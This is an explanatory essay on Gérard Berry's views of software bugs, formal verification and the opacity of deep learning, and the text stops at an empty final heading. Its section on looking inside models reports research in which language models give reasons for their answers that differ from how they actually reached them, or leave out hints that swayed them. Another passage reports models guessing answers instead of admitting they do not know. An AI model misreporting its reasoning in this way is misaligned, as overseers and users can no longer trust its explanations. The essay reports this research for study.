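# Gérard Berry on the limits of machine learning: opacity, errors and certification

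## Who is Gérard Berry, and what does he demand of software that lives depend on?

Gérard Berry is a French computer scientist best known for Esterel, a programming language for systems that must react on time, such as flight controls. He has spent most of his career on software whose failure can kill people. From 2012 to 2019 he held the first permanent chair of computer science at the Collège de France, the Paris institution whose professors lecture free to the public. In 2014 he received the Gold Medal of the CNRS, the French national research agency. In his last year at the Collège he discussed deep learning, which fits the numerical weights of a many-layered neural network to data instead of using rules written by hand. In *Où va l’informatique ?* (2019), a lecture of 23 January, he credited it with great successes but added that understanding and explanation were still missing.

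### Esterel and the infinitely fast computer

Berry met his first computer in 1968, as a student at the École Polytechnique, and spent the 1970s on the mathematics of programming. Esterel began in 1982, when a magazine ran a race for toy robot cars on an unknown track. Berry's laboratory, which mixed computer scientists with control engineers, entered a car, as he told Schafer (2014) in *Entre recherche et industrie, langages et inter-section des sciences*. The existing languages had no good way to express time and events, so Berry proposed programming as if the computer were infinitely fast. He recalled in an interview with Communications of the ACM after the medal that people told him this was nonsense. He replied that a computer only has to be as fast as the process it controls.

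Assuming that computation takes no time makes a program's behaviour repeatable. An ordinary control program consists of several tasks running side by side, and the operating system decides which of them gets the processor. If one task writes the speed while another reads it, the result depends on which goes first. The same inputs can then produce different behaviour on two runs, and engineers may be unable to reproduce a fault. Esterel divides execution into instants. At each instant the program reads its input signals, all the parallel branches react to the same signals, and the outputs appear in that same instant. The compiler orders the calculations according to their dependencies, and rejects the program if it finds no consistent order. One sequence of inputs therefore gives exactly one sequence of outputs. Real computers do take time, so engineers must still check that the longest reaction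 finishes before the next event arrives.

Languages built on this principle are called synchronous, and French groups developed two others, Lustre and Signal, in the same years. In *Le développement du logiciel*, slides for a CNRS talk, Berry (2022) complained that in Stateflow, a rival graphical tool, the order of execution depends instead on where the boxes are placed in the drawing.

Dassault adopted Esterel for its work on the Rafale fighter. In 2000 a company called Esterel Technologies was formed around the language, and Berry joined it as scientific director. In 2003 the company bought SCADE, a design tool based on Lustre that Airbus was already using, and added several of Esterel's ideas to it. By 2014 SCADE 6 had 250 customers in aviation, rail and other industries, and the American firm ANSYS had bought the company. Abiteboul, Fribourg and Goubault-Larrecq note in *Gérard Berry*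 (2014) that Berry was only the second computer scientist to win the CNRS Gold Medal. In his acceptance speech, *Discours de Gérard Berry, Médaille d’or du CNRS* (2014), he said he had always refused doubtful practical compromises that save time now and cause serious problems later.

### A stupid and obedient machine

Berry's view of computers has hardly changed in thirty years. In October 1996, four months after the first Ariane 5 rocket exploded, he gave managers a talk on bugs, *Logiciels* (1996). He asked them to imagine describing every detail of how a company runs to people who are totally stupid and totally obedient. Sensible colleagues correct a bad instruction, but a computer carries it out exactly as given. Unlike mechanical parts, a program has no tolerances, so two extra characters can change it completely.

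He has taught schoolchildren the same lesson by playing a robot they had to steer across the classroom. One child told him to lift his left leg, another told him to lift his right, and he fell. His own racing car had done something similar. It recorded a photographer's flash on its trial lap, and on the next lap it braked hard at the same spot while going down the straight at full speed.

People quote the cruder version of Berry's view. Nicolas Martin opened a Sorbonne round table in March 2018 with Berry's remark that the computer is dangerous because it is "complètement con" (roughly, "bloody stupid"), not because it has any extra consciousness. *À quand un Nobel pour une Intelligence artificielle ?* (April 2018) transcribes the discussion. Laurence Devillers, a computer scientist on the panel, mostly agreed, but objected that such systems can beat people at very narrow tasks. Berry would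 probably not dispute this, since he also calls computers very fast and very exact.

It follows from this picture that a bug is a mistake by the people who made the program. The mistake makes the program depart from its specification (a precise statement of what it must do) or from what its makers intended.

### Zero or one

The IRSN, France's institute for nuclear safety, once asked Berry to assess the emergency shutdown systems of power stations, which depend on software. Its scientific council wanted to know the probability that a bug remained in the program. In *Où va l’informatique ?* (2019), a talk he gave on 17 April to the École de Paris du management, Berry recalled answering that the probability was zero if there was no bug and one if there was. The council objected that any breakdown has a probability, which is never zero or one. Berry then asked for the probability that Pythagoras's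 theorem is true. When they called this a stupid question, he replied that theirs was the same, because a program is a theorem, not a machine, and a theorem never breaks down.

Berry is right that software does not wear out, so an error that shows up today was there from the start. Engineers trained on mechanical parts tend to get this wrong. His example in 1996 was Ariane 5, which still ran a routine from Ariane 4 that it did not need. The routine converted the rocket's horizontal speed from a longer format into a 16-bit number. Ariane 5 picked up speed faster than its predecessor, the number became too large for 16 bits, and the guidance unit reported a breakdown and shut itself off. A second, identical unit did the same a few milliseconds later. Berry said that a hundred rockets would all have blown up at the same place. Two independent parts that each fail once in a thousand flights fail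 together only once in a million, but when a program fails, a second copy given the same data fails too.

The council's question still has a sensible answer. Suppose the program contains a bug that one situation in 10,000 triggers. The program is certainly wrong, and it will fail on about one shutdown in 10,000, because the state of the reactor varies from one emergency to the next. The people living near the plant care about that rate. Berry himself acknowledged in 1996 that a bug in business software mostly shows up only in a specific case, for instance with a graphics card of which a thousand exist in the world.

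Probability can also describe the assessor's ignorance. The millionth decimal of pi is a fixed digit, yet somebody who has not looked it up is right to give one chance in ten that it is a 7. An inspector who has read the code and the test reports is in the same position about a bug, and might put the chance that one exists at 5 percent. If such a bug would cause a failure once in 10,000 shutdowns, the chance of failure at the next shutdown is 0.05 × 1/10,000, or one in 200,000. The 5 percent is hard to defend, and on this point Berry's older wording is better than his anecdote. In 1996 he said only that the probability of bugs has no very precise meaning, and that this is true "in large part". He also said that nobody in the world can claim to have removed every bug from a program. If that is so, people need some way to say how unsure they are that bugs remain.

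The comparison with Pythagoras also skips a step. Somebody has to write a specification before anyone can prove that a program meets it. The theorem would be the statement that the program meets its specification, since a program by itself is neither true nor false.

A software error that is certain to occur can pose a risk that varies, as a failure in the Gulf War shows. On 25 February 1991 a Patriot battery at Dhahran, in Saudi Arabia, missed an incoming Scud missile, and 28 soldiers died. The battery's clock counted tenths of a second, and the software multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, one tenth has infinitely many digits (0.000110011001100…), and the program kept only those that fitted its 24-bit register. Each tick therefore lost about 0.000000095 seconds. Over 100 hours, or 3,600,000 ticks, the loss adds up to 0.34 seconds, in which a Scud travels more than 500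 metres. On his slide of 23 January 2019, Berry gives the 0.34 seconds as the loss after 110 hours, but 110 hours would give 0.38.

Every battery with that software had the error, but it mattered only after the battery had been running for a long time. The official remedy was to restart it every few hours. After one hour the clock was off by 0.0034 seconds, so an afternoon's test would probably not have revealed the problem.

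### Testing and proof

Berry likes to quote the Dutch programming pioneer Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can find bugs but cannot show that there are none. A routine that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, about 18 billion billion, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about 585 years. Testing a random sample can easily miss rare bugs. A program that fails on one input in 10,000 still has a 37 percent chance of passing 10,000 random tests.

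The alternative is formal verification, in which a computer produces or checks a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification on every allowed input. In the January 2019 lecture, Berry showed the engine-control software of the Toyota Camry, whose safety architecture the expert witness Michael Barr had called "a house of cards". Berry said we are not condemned to bugs of this kind, because program analysis that serious industries already use can detect them. He named abstract interpretation, the B method and automatic logic solvers.

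Abstract interpretation, developed by Patrick and Radhia Cousot, computes with sets of possible values instead of single ones. If x is any number from 0 to 10, then 2x + 1 lies between 1 and 21. If the program uses the result to pick an entry from a table of 32, this one calculation shows that no run can reach outside the table, whatever the value of x. On Ariane 5, an analysis of this sort that started from the new trajectory would have found speeds above 32,767, the largest value that a signed 16-bit number can hold, and raised an alarm at the fatal conversion. A sound tool of this type will not miss an error of the kind it looks for, but it may warn of one that cannot happen. For x − x, for example, plain interval arithmetic treats the two x's as unrelated and gives a range from −10 to 10, although the answer is always 0.

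In Jean-Raymond Abrial's B method, engineers first write a specification in logic of what the system must guarantee, for example that two trains never occupy the same section of track. They then add detail in stages until they have executable code, proving at every stage that the new version respects the one before. Berry's favourite example is the driverless line 14 of the Paris metro. In April 2019 he said that the software of lines 1 and 14 had never needed testing, because it had been mathematically verified.

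Taken literally, that is hard to believe. Berry cites no document for it, and his example changes. In a later talk, *Le logiciel, sa construction et ses bugs* (2023), the industrial system "not tested but verified" is the RER A, a suburban railway. A proof can reasonably replace tests of the code it covers, but it cannot show that the brakes stop a train within the distance the specification assumes, or that the track sensors report correctly. Checking those things requires running trains. The safest reading is that proof replaced some of the software tests.

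A proof also does not persuade people who cannot follow it. During the discussion in 1996, an audience member recalled that the Paris transport operator's safety commission had delayed the software of another suburban line. The commission was used to electrical relays, whose every state it could list. The operator's side brought in Abrial, but the commission found the method too complicated to understand, and the transport minister eventually decided in Abrial's favour.

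CompCert is the better example because outsiders have tried to break it. It is a compiler, a program that translates source code, in this case C, into machine instructions. Xavier Leroy, who also became a professor at the Collège de France, built it with colleagues in Coq, a system that checks each step of a proof. According to the CompCert project, the theorem they proved is that the executable behaves exactly as the semantics of the source program specifies. Berry says Leroy has proved that the compiler contains no errors at all, while its competitors still have plenty.

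Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested compilers for three years with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared what the results did. If two disagreed, at least one compiler was wrong. They reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler they tested crashed on some valid program and silently mistranslated another. *Liveness-Driven Random Program Generation* (2017) notes that the finds included bugs in the unverified parts of CompCert. But by early 2011, after about six years of processor time, CompCert's development version was the only compiler tested in which Csmith could find no wrong translation. The passage reporting this, reprinted in *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019), adds that CompCert had none of the bugs the team had found in the middle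 stages of all the other compilers. This is unusually good evidence for formal proof, since the testers were independent and their tool had found wrong translations in every other compiler, but it does not support a claim of "no error".

### What a proof leaves open

Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, examined where CompCert could still produce wrong code. The proof relies on mathematical models of C and of the processor's instructions, and a mistake in either model can make a valid proof worthless. Errors can also come from the way the compiler calls some external algorithms. Version 2.4, for example, mistranslated a small program split over two files because of an analysis that went wrong only when the files were linked together. The program printed 2 instead of 0.

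The hardware can be at fault too. Intel's 1994 Pentium made errors in division, and Berry had heard that this cost 300 million dollars. Most importantly, the specification can be wrong, and it can be checked only against what people want. Berry says in the 2023 talk that the Boeing 737 Max crashed because of a bug in the overall design of the system, not in the software. If so, proving the code correct would not have prevented the crashes. In his 2022 slides, he calls the refining of specifications a nest of bugs.

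Berry does not ask for proof of all software. When someone suggested a law requiring it in 2023, he said this was impossible because there are too few people who can do it and too many millions of lines of code. He can live with bugs in telephone apps, but finds them unacceptable in software that controls trains, cars or other dangerous processes. He wants such software to be certified, meaning that an authority accepts the system as safe enough for a stated use on documented evidence, as already happens for aircraft. He uses "sûreté" (safety) to mean that a system works correctly in all cases, and distinguishes it from "sécurité", protection against attack. Meeting that standard of safety requires a specification that defines the cases, and evidence that covers more than the cases someone has tested.

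### How a neural network comes about

Nobody writes a neural network's behaviour down in this way. Its basic unit takes some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and passes on the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. Many such units form a layer, each layer feeds the next, and a large network can have billions of weights. Engineers choose the layout and write the training program, but not the weights, which usually start as random numbers. At the Sorbonne round table that April transcribed, Jean Ponce of the École normale supérieure compared training to turning knobs. The training program feeds in a picture that a person has labelled, say, "dog", and measures how far the network's output is from that label. It then calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the error, adjusts all the weights slightly and repeats the process with more pictures, often millions.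 Ponce added that the method works only if the pictures in use have the same statistical distribution as the pictures in training. A conventional programmer would have to write rules for recognising a dog in a picture, and a colleague could try to prove the code correct against a written definition. In training, labelled examples replace that definition, and they specify the answer only for the pictures that somebody has labelled.

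## Why does Berry say that deep learning works without being understood?

In his April 2019 talk, Berry said he preferred the term "recentrage sur les données" (refocusing on data) to "artificial intelligence". He called this refocusing a great change, but said that scientists have only a very vague idea of why and how deep learning algorithms work.

Berry says computing rests on four pillars: data, algorithms, programs and machines. His January 2019 slides include a diagram of them for 2007, with calculation and databases at the centre, and another for 2019, with data at the centre. He made this change because data had become massive and statistical methods such as deep learning could exploit them.

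"Artificial intelligence" is much harder to define. The mathematician Cédric Villani, who wrote a report on it for the French president in 2018, recalls in Regards' *L'IA rend fou* that he could offer only a "pseudo-definition" of AI as any electronic technique that automates a task people would have thought reserved for humans. Whether a technique counts as AI then depends on what people expected beforehand. Berry complained in *Algorithmes, machines et langages* (2022), the summary of his last year of teaching, that the miracles and fears people associate with AI have little to do with the reality, which he agreed was impressive.

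His own term does not fit every case either. He admired AlphaGo Zero, a program that started with only the rules of the board game go and mastered it using data it produced by playing against itself.

### Understanding and explainability

On a January 2019 slide about medicine, Berry described understanding and explainability as still missing. Understanding would mean knowing why training produces networks that also work on new examples. Explainability means being able to give the reasons for one output in terms a person can check.

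The network that made deep learning famous shows the puzzle about training. Geoffrey Hinton's team entered it in ImageNet, a contest in labelling photographs, in 2012. *Explaining AI systems* (Berkouk, Arfaoui and Pialat, 2025), written for the CNIL, the French data protection authority, reports that the network improved on the best error rate by about 10 points. The network had 60 million weights, or adjustable numbers, and the collection held 1.2 million pictures, so there were 50 weights for every picture. A statistician would expect such a network to memorise the pictures and then fail on new ones.

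Networks of this kind can memorise their training data. In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues gave training pictures random labels, which contain nothing that could help with a new picture, and standard networks still learned them almost perfectly. With the correct labels, the same networks did well on pictures they had never seen, so their size and layout alone cannot explain the success. When the magazine Nota (2023) asked the machine learning researcher François Fleuret how such programs do what they do, he gave much the same answer as Berry: "on ne sait pas" (we don't know).

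Berkouk and colleagues imagine a hand-written program that tells cats from giraffes to show what explaining a single output looks like. Its author knows that giraffes have long necks, so the program measures how much of the animal is neck and answers "giraffe" above 30 percent. In their invented figures, 97 percent of giraffes and 5 percent of cats pass that threshold. When the program mistakes a cat for a giraffe, anybody can check the measurement and see why. A neural network also does only simple arithmetic, and an engineer can print out every step. But people call it a black box because the intermediate numbers do not represent neck length or anything else its makers had in mind.

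Hand-written programs can be opaque too. Berkouk and colleagues cite a 2023 report on French administrations that cannot explain the results of fairly simple rules for calculating benefits. The administrations' code is decades old, and each change in the law has added another layer. Somebody with enough time could still work out the reasons by reading the code, but would learn almost nothing from reading a neural network's millions of weights.

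### The heart as a model and as data

On the same slide, Berry compares the analysis of massive data with modelling, using the heart as an example of something people can model with mathematical laws. He says models can explain, simulate and predict, provided that experiments confirm them.

A very simple model shows the difference. For a thin-walled sphere under pressure, the stress in the wall is

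stress = pressure × radius / (2 × wall thickness).

Suppose a patient's blood pressure rises by half, from 120 to 180. If the heart's radius stays the same, its wall must also become half as thick again, say 15 millimetres instead of 10, to keep the stress the same. The formula thus gives a reason why hearts thicken under high blood pressure. It also predicts that lowering the pressure will reduce the stress on the wall. Berry's condition about experiments matters because a real heart is neither thin-walled nor a sphere.

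A classifier trained on thousands of scans that cardiologists have marked as healthy or diseased might give a new scan a score of 0.92 for "diseased". It may well detect disease more reliably than the formula, but a doctor cannot tell from the score what lowering the blood pressure would do. The score may not even depend on the heart. If a hospital scans its sickest patients on one machine, the network can classify scans accurately by recognising that machine's images. Berry's slide makes the general point that correlation is neither explanation nor causation.

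Berry left open whether the lack of explanation matters, adding "problème ou pas ?" (a problem or not?). The answer depends on how the network is used. A missing explanation does little harm if the network only sorts scans so that a radiologist reads the most worrying ones first, but it matters much more if a surgeon operates because of the network's score.

At the bottom of the slide, Berry asked whether models and learning might be combined. In the heart example, a network could measure the radius and the wall thickness on the scan, and the formula could then give the stress. A cardiologist could check those measurements on the scan with a ruler, even though nobody would understand the network any better.

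### Doctors cannot always explain either

In January 2019, Berry asked his audience whether we can trust an algorithm that cannot explain its decisions, and who is responsible if a diagnosis is wrong. He then asked whether doctors can always explain their own decisions.

Doctors often cannot explain how they reach a diagnosis. An experienced dermatologist may recognise a melanoma at a glance and find the reasons afterwards. In April, Berry said that learning algorithms could already detect melanomas from a phone photograph better than a doctor, though he named no study. It seems inconsistent for patients to accept an unexplained judgement from a specialist with a good record but refuse one from a program with a better record.

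It is hard to know how far a track record applies to new cases. A dermatologist who did well with last year's patients will probably do well with this year's, and can order a test or ask a colleague when something looks strange. A network's record holds for pictures like those used to measure it, but the network may give a confident score for a picture unlike any of them. The patient can also hold the dermatologist to account. Berry's comparison is a good reply to anyone who demands an explanation for every decision, but a program still has to be shown to deserve the trust that the doctor has.

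### Engines came before their theory

Berry's longest remarks on the subject are replies to a listener he calls GG, in his slides of 20 February 2019, *Compléments et réponses aux questions*. GG, who had worked on computer vision, distinguished descriptive knowledge, about the state of the world, from operative knowledge, about how to process data. GG wrote that this distinction is no longer clear in neural networks, and that when people mix the two too much, they have trouble explaining why something works or proving anything.

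Berry answered "oui, mais" (yes, but). He said that engineers often get things working before they understand them, and that many do only this all their lives. He gave mechanical engines, much of electricity, circuit design and ordinary programming as examples. People learned only recently how to specify what it means for a program to solve a problem, and even more recently how to verify, in some cases, that it does. He also asked why people shouldn't carry on with something that succeeds.

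History supports Berry, because steam engines also worked before there was a theory to explain them. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of mines in 1712, and Sadi Carnot founded the theory of heat engines in 1824. But boilers kept exploding in the meantime, and a mechanic could open an engine and see what each valve was for, whereas engineers know every operation in a neural network but cannot say what most of them are for.

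Berry was answering a question about research, and probably meant only that researchers need not wait for a theory. A broader reading would also be hard to reconcile with the rest of his work, because by the same reasoning Toyota could have called its engine software a success and carried on.

### Why a SAT solver is easier to trust

In the same reply, Berry wrote that SAT has no more theory behind it than deep learning. A SAT solver looks for true or false values that satisfy a logical formula, or shows that none exist. Take the formula

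(a or b) and (not a or c) and (not b or not c).

Setting a and c to true and b to false satisfies all three brackets. With 100 variables there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, far too many to try one by one, yet solvers regularly handle industrial formulas with far more variables. Computer scientists believe that the worst cases take exponential time, and Berry says this belief long held back the search for efficient methods. He says modern methods work very well on important practical problems "sans qu’on sache vraiment pourquoi" (without anyone really knowing why).

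Berry thought the two mysteries might have the same cause, since people speak of learning in SAT too. The link is weak because the two kinds of learning differ. When a SAT solver's choices lead to a contradiction, it identifies which ones caused it and adds a rule that excludes that combination. The rule follows logically from the original formula, whereas a neural network's weights come from examples, and nothing guarantees that what they encode will be true of the next case.

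The more important difference is that the answers can be checked. Berry (2018) told students in Bordeaux that a proposed solution to a problem of this kind is easy to verify, even if finding it is hard. Anyone can check the three values above by putting them into the formula, without knowing how the solver found them or trusting the people who wrote it.

An answer of "no solution" is harder to justify, because there are no values to try. Berry gives the hard case of fitting 15 pigeons into 14 holes without sharing. A person sees at once that this is impossible. The obvious formula for the problem has 210 variables, one for each pairing of a pigeon with a hole, and standard solvers need a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of pigeons. A solver can justify a "no solution" answer by recording every deduction it made, so that a separate, much simpler program can check the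 record.

Mathematicians have accepted results on this basis. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a solver to find out whether whole numbers can be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour. They found that this can be done for the numbers up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825. The proof took up about 200 terabytes, which is too long for a person to read, but a program has checked it.

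A diagnosis rarely comes with anything like this. If a program reports a melanoma, a doctor can remove the mole and have a laboratory examine it. If it reports a harmless mole, the doctor usually leaves it in place, and a mistake may be discovered only after the cancer has spread. It can therefore be dangerous not to know why a network classifies a mole as harmless, whereas not knowing why a solver is fast does no such harm.

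### How far from real intelligence?

Berry said in April 2019 that image recognition and translation performed very well but remained very far from real intelligence. When an audience member doubted that self-driving cars could match the imagination and emotion of an average driver, he replied that humans are rather bad at driving and that it is very unwise to call anything impossible. He noted that linguists had said machine translation was impossible and that people had thought computers could never win at go. But he added that a go player can lose and play again, which is not the case in life. He also said that computers sorely lacked humour, which he thought might take them longest to acquire. In February, he had asked who really knows what machine learning will or will not be able to do.

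Berry's warning has held up better than his estimate of how far AI still had to go. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, more than three years after these talks, and language models now write working programs and mathematical proofs. In *Let's Talk AI with Bernhard Steffen* (2025), Steffen, a computer scientist in Dortmund, says he has trouble naming any human capability that future AI could not reach.

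Seven weeks after ChatGPT's release, Berry still told an audience, when discussing specifications for ordinary software, that one has to tell the machine everything precisely because it is not intelligent. A language model will accept a vague request and fill in the gaps, but the user may have wanted something else. In *AI for software engineering*, Meyer (2025) treats writing prompts as a form of requirements engineering, which means establishing what a program should do, and calls this one of the toughest parts of software engineering. He proposes combining AI's creativity with formal specifications and proof, which would give AI-written programs an independent check like the one SAT solvers already have.

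### Looking inside

Researchers have studied explainability extensively since Berry's slides. Berkouk and colleagues counted more than 15,000 papers on "explainable AI" since 2016, but noted in July 2025 that no method had scientific consensus behind it. One common method colours the pixels that contributed most to a classification. On a scan, this might reveal that a network relied on the corner of the image instead of the heart. Steffen and Steffen consider such heat maps obsolete for language models, and suggest asking the model for its reasons instead.

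The reasons a model gives for an answer may not be the real ones. In March 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which traced computations inside the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model added 36 and 59, one group of internal features computed the approximate size of the sum while another computed that it must end in 5. When asked how it had reached 95, however, the model described the school method of adding the units and carrying the one.

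The team could also test some of its findings by changing the model's internal activity. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas before answering Austin. It answered Sacramento when the researchers replaced those features with the ones for California. This is much better evidence than a heat map because it shows that the intermediate step affected the answer. But the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured just part of what the model was doing.

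Newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning can leave out something that influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, also from 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues put hints about the answer into test questions and looked at the cases where a model changed its answer to match the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent. A doctor who reads such reasoning may catch a mistake in it, but even when the reasoning looks sensible, something else may have decided the answer.

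## How do the errors of a learned system differ from bugs?

Berry said in April 2019 that a bug is a human breakdown. One of his January slides gives the example of a French heart clinic whose angiography room failed to start one 29 February in the 2000s. Presumably somebody had written a calendar rule that got leap years wrong. Anyone could have reproduced the failure by setting the clock to that date, and a programmer could have fixed it by changing a few lines.

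A classifier can be wrong without any such mistake. Suppose a network sorts photographs of moles, and 100 of the moles look exactly alike although three of them are malignant. The network makes three errors if it labels them all harmless and 97 if it labels them all malignant. These errors occur because the photographs do not contain the information needed to tell the moles apart, even though the computer does every multiplication correctly and no line of the program needs repair.

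Engineers can reduce other errors by retraining the network with more examples. But retraining changes weights throughout the network and may cause errors in cases it used to get right. The Patriot's clock error, by contrast, came from one multiplication that a programmer could identify.

Berry's claim still holds for part of the process. People choose the examples, decide what the training should minimise and deploy the network in a hospital, and they can do any of this badly. The training program can also contain ordinary bugs. But a network can give wrong answers even if everyone did their job well.

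### The symposia on medical imaging

Berry came to machine learning late. He lists it as a new research subject for 2017–2018 in the Collège's yearbook, and says that the young researcher he had hired for it had no tangible results yet. He also organised two one-day symposia on AI in medical imaging. According to its programme, Collège de France's *Imagerie médicale et apprentissage automatique* (2018), the first brought together researchers, companies, doctors and lawyers on 2 May. Francis Besse, from the clinic with the leap-year problem, spoke there about why radiologists both hope for AI and fear it.

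For the second, on 23 April 2019, Collège de France's *L'imagerie médicale à l'heure de l'IA* (2019) announced that Yann LeCun, one of the founders of deep learning, would contribute to Berry's opening talk. Late that afternoon Olivier Grisel, an engineer at the research institute Inria, discussed whether deep learning algorithms can be trusted in *Peut-on faire confiance aux algorithmes d'apprentissage profond ?* (2019). He began with the claim that an algorithm is a mathematical construction and therefore cannot be wrong. He did not attribute the claim to anyone, but it is close to Berry's reply to the nuclear experts that a program is a theorem.

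Grisel answered by distinguishing the algorithm that produces a statistical model from labelled examples from the one that applies this model to new data. Both algorithms can work perfectly and still produce a wrong prediction if the model is bad. The causes he listed included faulty measurements, careless labels, too few examples, and examples that do not represent the people the model will be used on.

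### Unrepresentative data

The usual test of a model is cross-validation, which Grisel called the data scientist's seat belt. Engineers train the model on part of the labelled data and test it on the rest, then repeat this with different splits. They have to keep all the images of one patient on the same side of each split, since otherwise the network can score well by recognising the patient. But cross-validation will not reveal whether the dataset as a whole differs from the patients a hospital will see.

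An average can also hide a group for which the model works badly. Suppose a network is tested on 10,000 people and is right for 97 percent of the 9,000 in the majority but only 77 percent of the 1,000 in a minority. It gives 8,730 + 770 = 9,500 correct answers, or 95 percent, which sounds fine. Grisel therefore recommended separate tests by age, gender, and ethnic or social origin.

Berry's January slide lists the reinforcement of bias as a risk of analysing massive data, but gives no example. Suppose two districts have 10,000 inhabitants each, and 200 people in each have a certain disease. Doctors have tested 60 percent of the first district and 20 percent of the second, so the records show 120 cases in the first and 40 in the second. A program trained on these records will estimate that the disease is three times as common in the first district. If the health service then moves its tests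 to where the program predicts most cases, next year's records will show an even larger gap, and training on them will make the estimate worse, even though every record is true and every calculation is correct.

Berry's DNA example is less clear. In January 2019 the Canadian television programme Marketplace sent the DNA of identical twins to five ancestry firms. As The Register reported in *DNAaaahahaha* (2019), 23andMe estimated that the sisters were about 40 percent Italian and 25 percent Eastern European, while MyHeritage estimated about 60 percent Balkan and 20 percent Greek. The family says its ancestors came from Sicily, Poland and Ukraine. Berry showed the story under the heading "beware of imitations" and wrote that he suspected the algorithms. Three months later, in *Les divers aspects de l'informatique en médecine* (2019), he called the five results consistent but very different,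 and suspected that the algorithms were not as good as the advertising.

The disagreement between firms need not come from a bug. Each firm probably compares customers with its own collection of reference DNA, and nobody has defined how much resemblance to which people makes someone "Italian". Different results for the twins from the same firm are harder to excuse. 23andMe found one sister 13 percent "broadly European" and the other 3 percent, although Yale researchers who studied the raw data said the numbers should have matched. Either the method is not robust, so tiny differences in the input change the answer, or the software has a bug, as The Register thought. Outsiders cannot tell which, because the software is proprietary. There is also no evidence that the firms used deep learning, so the example shows little about neural networks.

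### Unfamiliar inputs

A network trained only on animals still gives an answer when shown a picture of something else. In ENSTA Paris' *The unreasonable certainty of neural networks*, the researcher Gianni Franchi describes a classifier for cats, dogs and birds that receives a picture of a car. He says it will probably answer "dog", because dogs vary most in shape, and report 90 percent confidence.

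The arithmetic behind such a figure is simple. The last layer produces a score for each animal, and a standard formula called softmax turns the scores into percentages:

confidence in "dog" = e^(dog score) / (e^(cat score) + e^(dog score) + e^(bird score)).

If the car scores 4 for dog and 1 each for cat and bird, the probability of "dog" is 54.6 / (2.7 + 54.6 + 2.7), or 91 percent. The percentages for the three labels must add up to 100, with no option for "none of these", so the figure means only that the picture resembles a dog much more than a cat or a bird. Grisel distinguished the probability of a label given the picture from the probability of encountering such a picture. The second can be tiny even when the first is high, and a separate program can estimate the second and raise an alarm when it is too low.

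Franchi's more serious case is a self-driving car that meets a wild boar on a country road. If the network was trained on road signs, cars and common obstacles but not on boars, the car may keep driving towards it.

Franchi and Grisel recommend ensembles, which are several networks trained for the same task. When the networks disagree about a picture, the system can slow the car down or call a doctor. Franchi says that running many full-sized networks takes too much computing power, and has trained groups of smaller ones that perform about as well. But networks trained on the same pictures can all make the same mistake, just as both guidance units on Ariane 5 failed in the same way.

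### Misplaced confidence

Confidence can be wrong on familiar inputs too. Suppose a network labels 1,000 ordinary scans "healthy", each with 99 percent confidence, and 100 of the labels are wrong. If the confidence were justified, only about 10 would be. A hospital that asks a radiologist to check only the scans with a confidence below 95 percent will not catch any of the 100 mistakes.

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy at every level, so that it is right about 90 percent of the time when its confidence is 90 percent. Engineers can often correct the confidence scores afterwards by comparing them with results on labelled data, as Grisel recommended. In this example they would replace 99 percent with 90. The network would still make the same 100 mistakes, but the hospital would know to check these scans.

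Language models can reply that they do not know, unlike a system that must choose from a list of animals. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published in November, reports how often they guess instead. The firm, which tests AI models, asks factual questions on many subjects and calculates a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not answer correctly. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59 percent, and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol 55 percent. At a rate of 59 percent, a model that gets 600 of 1,000 questions right answers 236 of the other 400 wrongly and declines to answer 164.

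Google's models guess much less. Their guessing rate rose from 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon to 11 percent for its successor, Gemini 4 Carbon, as the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu) reported in *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026). With 600 right answers, 11 percent would mean 44 wrong ones. Yet Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), from October, ranked Carbon first on the question test overall. A model that refused every question would have a rate of zero and be useless, so the rate has to be read together with the number of right answers. Knowing more does not stop a model from guessing either, since only Claude Fable 5.2 answered more questions correctly than GPT-6.2 Astra.

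### Losing and playing again

Wrong moves do no harm when a program learns go. Following LeCun, Berry explains in his January slides that such a program learns only from winning or losing at the end of a game, so it needs an enormous amount of training. AlphaGo Zero played almost five million games against itself in three days. Berry distinguished go from real life because a car cannot be allowed to hit pedestrians in order to learn to avoid them.

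A learned system can practise in simulation, but only in the situations that the simulation contains. Berry is enthusiastic about simulation in general, but adds that nobody finds oil by drilling the map. Even in go, millions of practice games do not remove every weakness. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to find weaknesses in KataGo, a go program stronger than any human. The final version won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo, mostly by luring it into encircling patterns that it misjudged.

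Berry does not trust human drivers either. He said in the April debate that their ability to anticipate danger varies between countries and between drivers. Carmakers computerised braking first, because each wheel needs a different force depending on the road, and a driver with two legs cannot work four brake pedals. He thought people were good at inventing but often very mediocre the rest of the time.

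Berry is right to compare machines with real drivers rather than perfect ones, but his examples do not settle the matter. Engineers wrote the rules for anti-lock brakes and could check them against a specification, which nobody can do for a network that has to recognise a boar. He expected the difficulty to disappear once all cars were autonomous and communicated with each other, but they would still have to recognise boars. He also blamed human error, not technical failure, for the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, but a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island while a light suggested that it had closed, and the Chernobyl reactor had a dangerous design.

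### Trials instead of proofs

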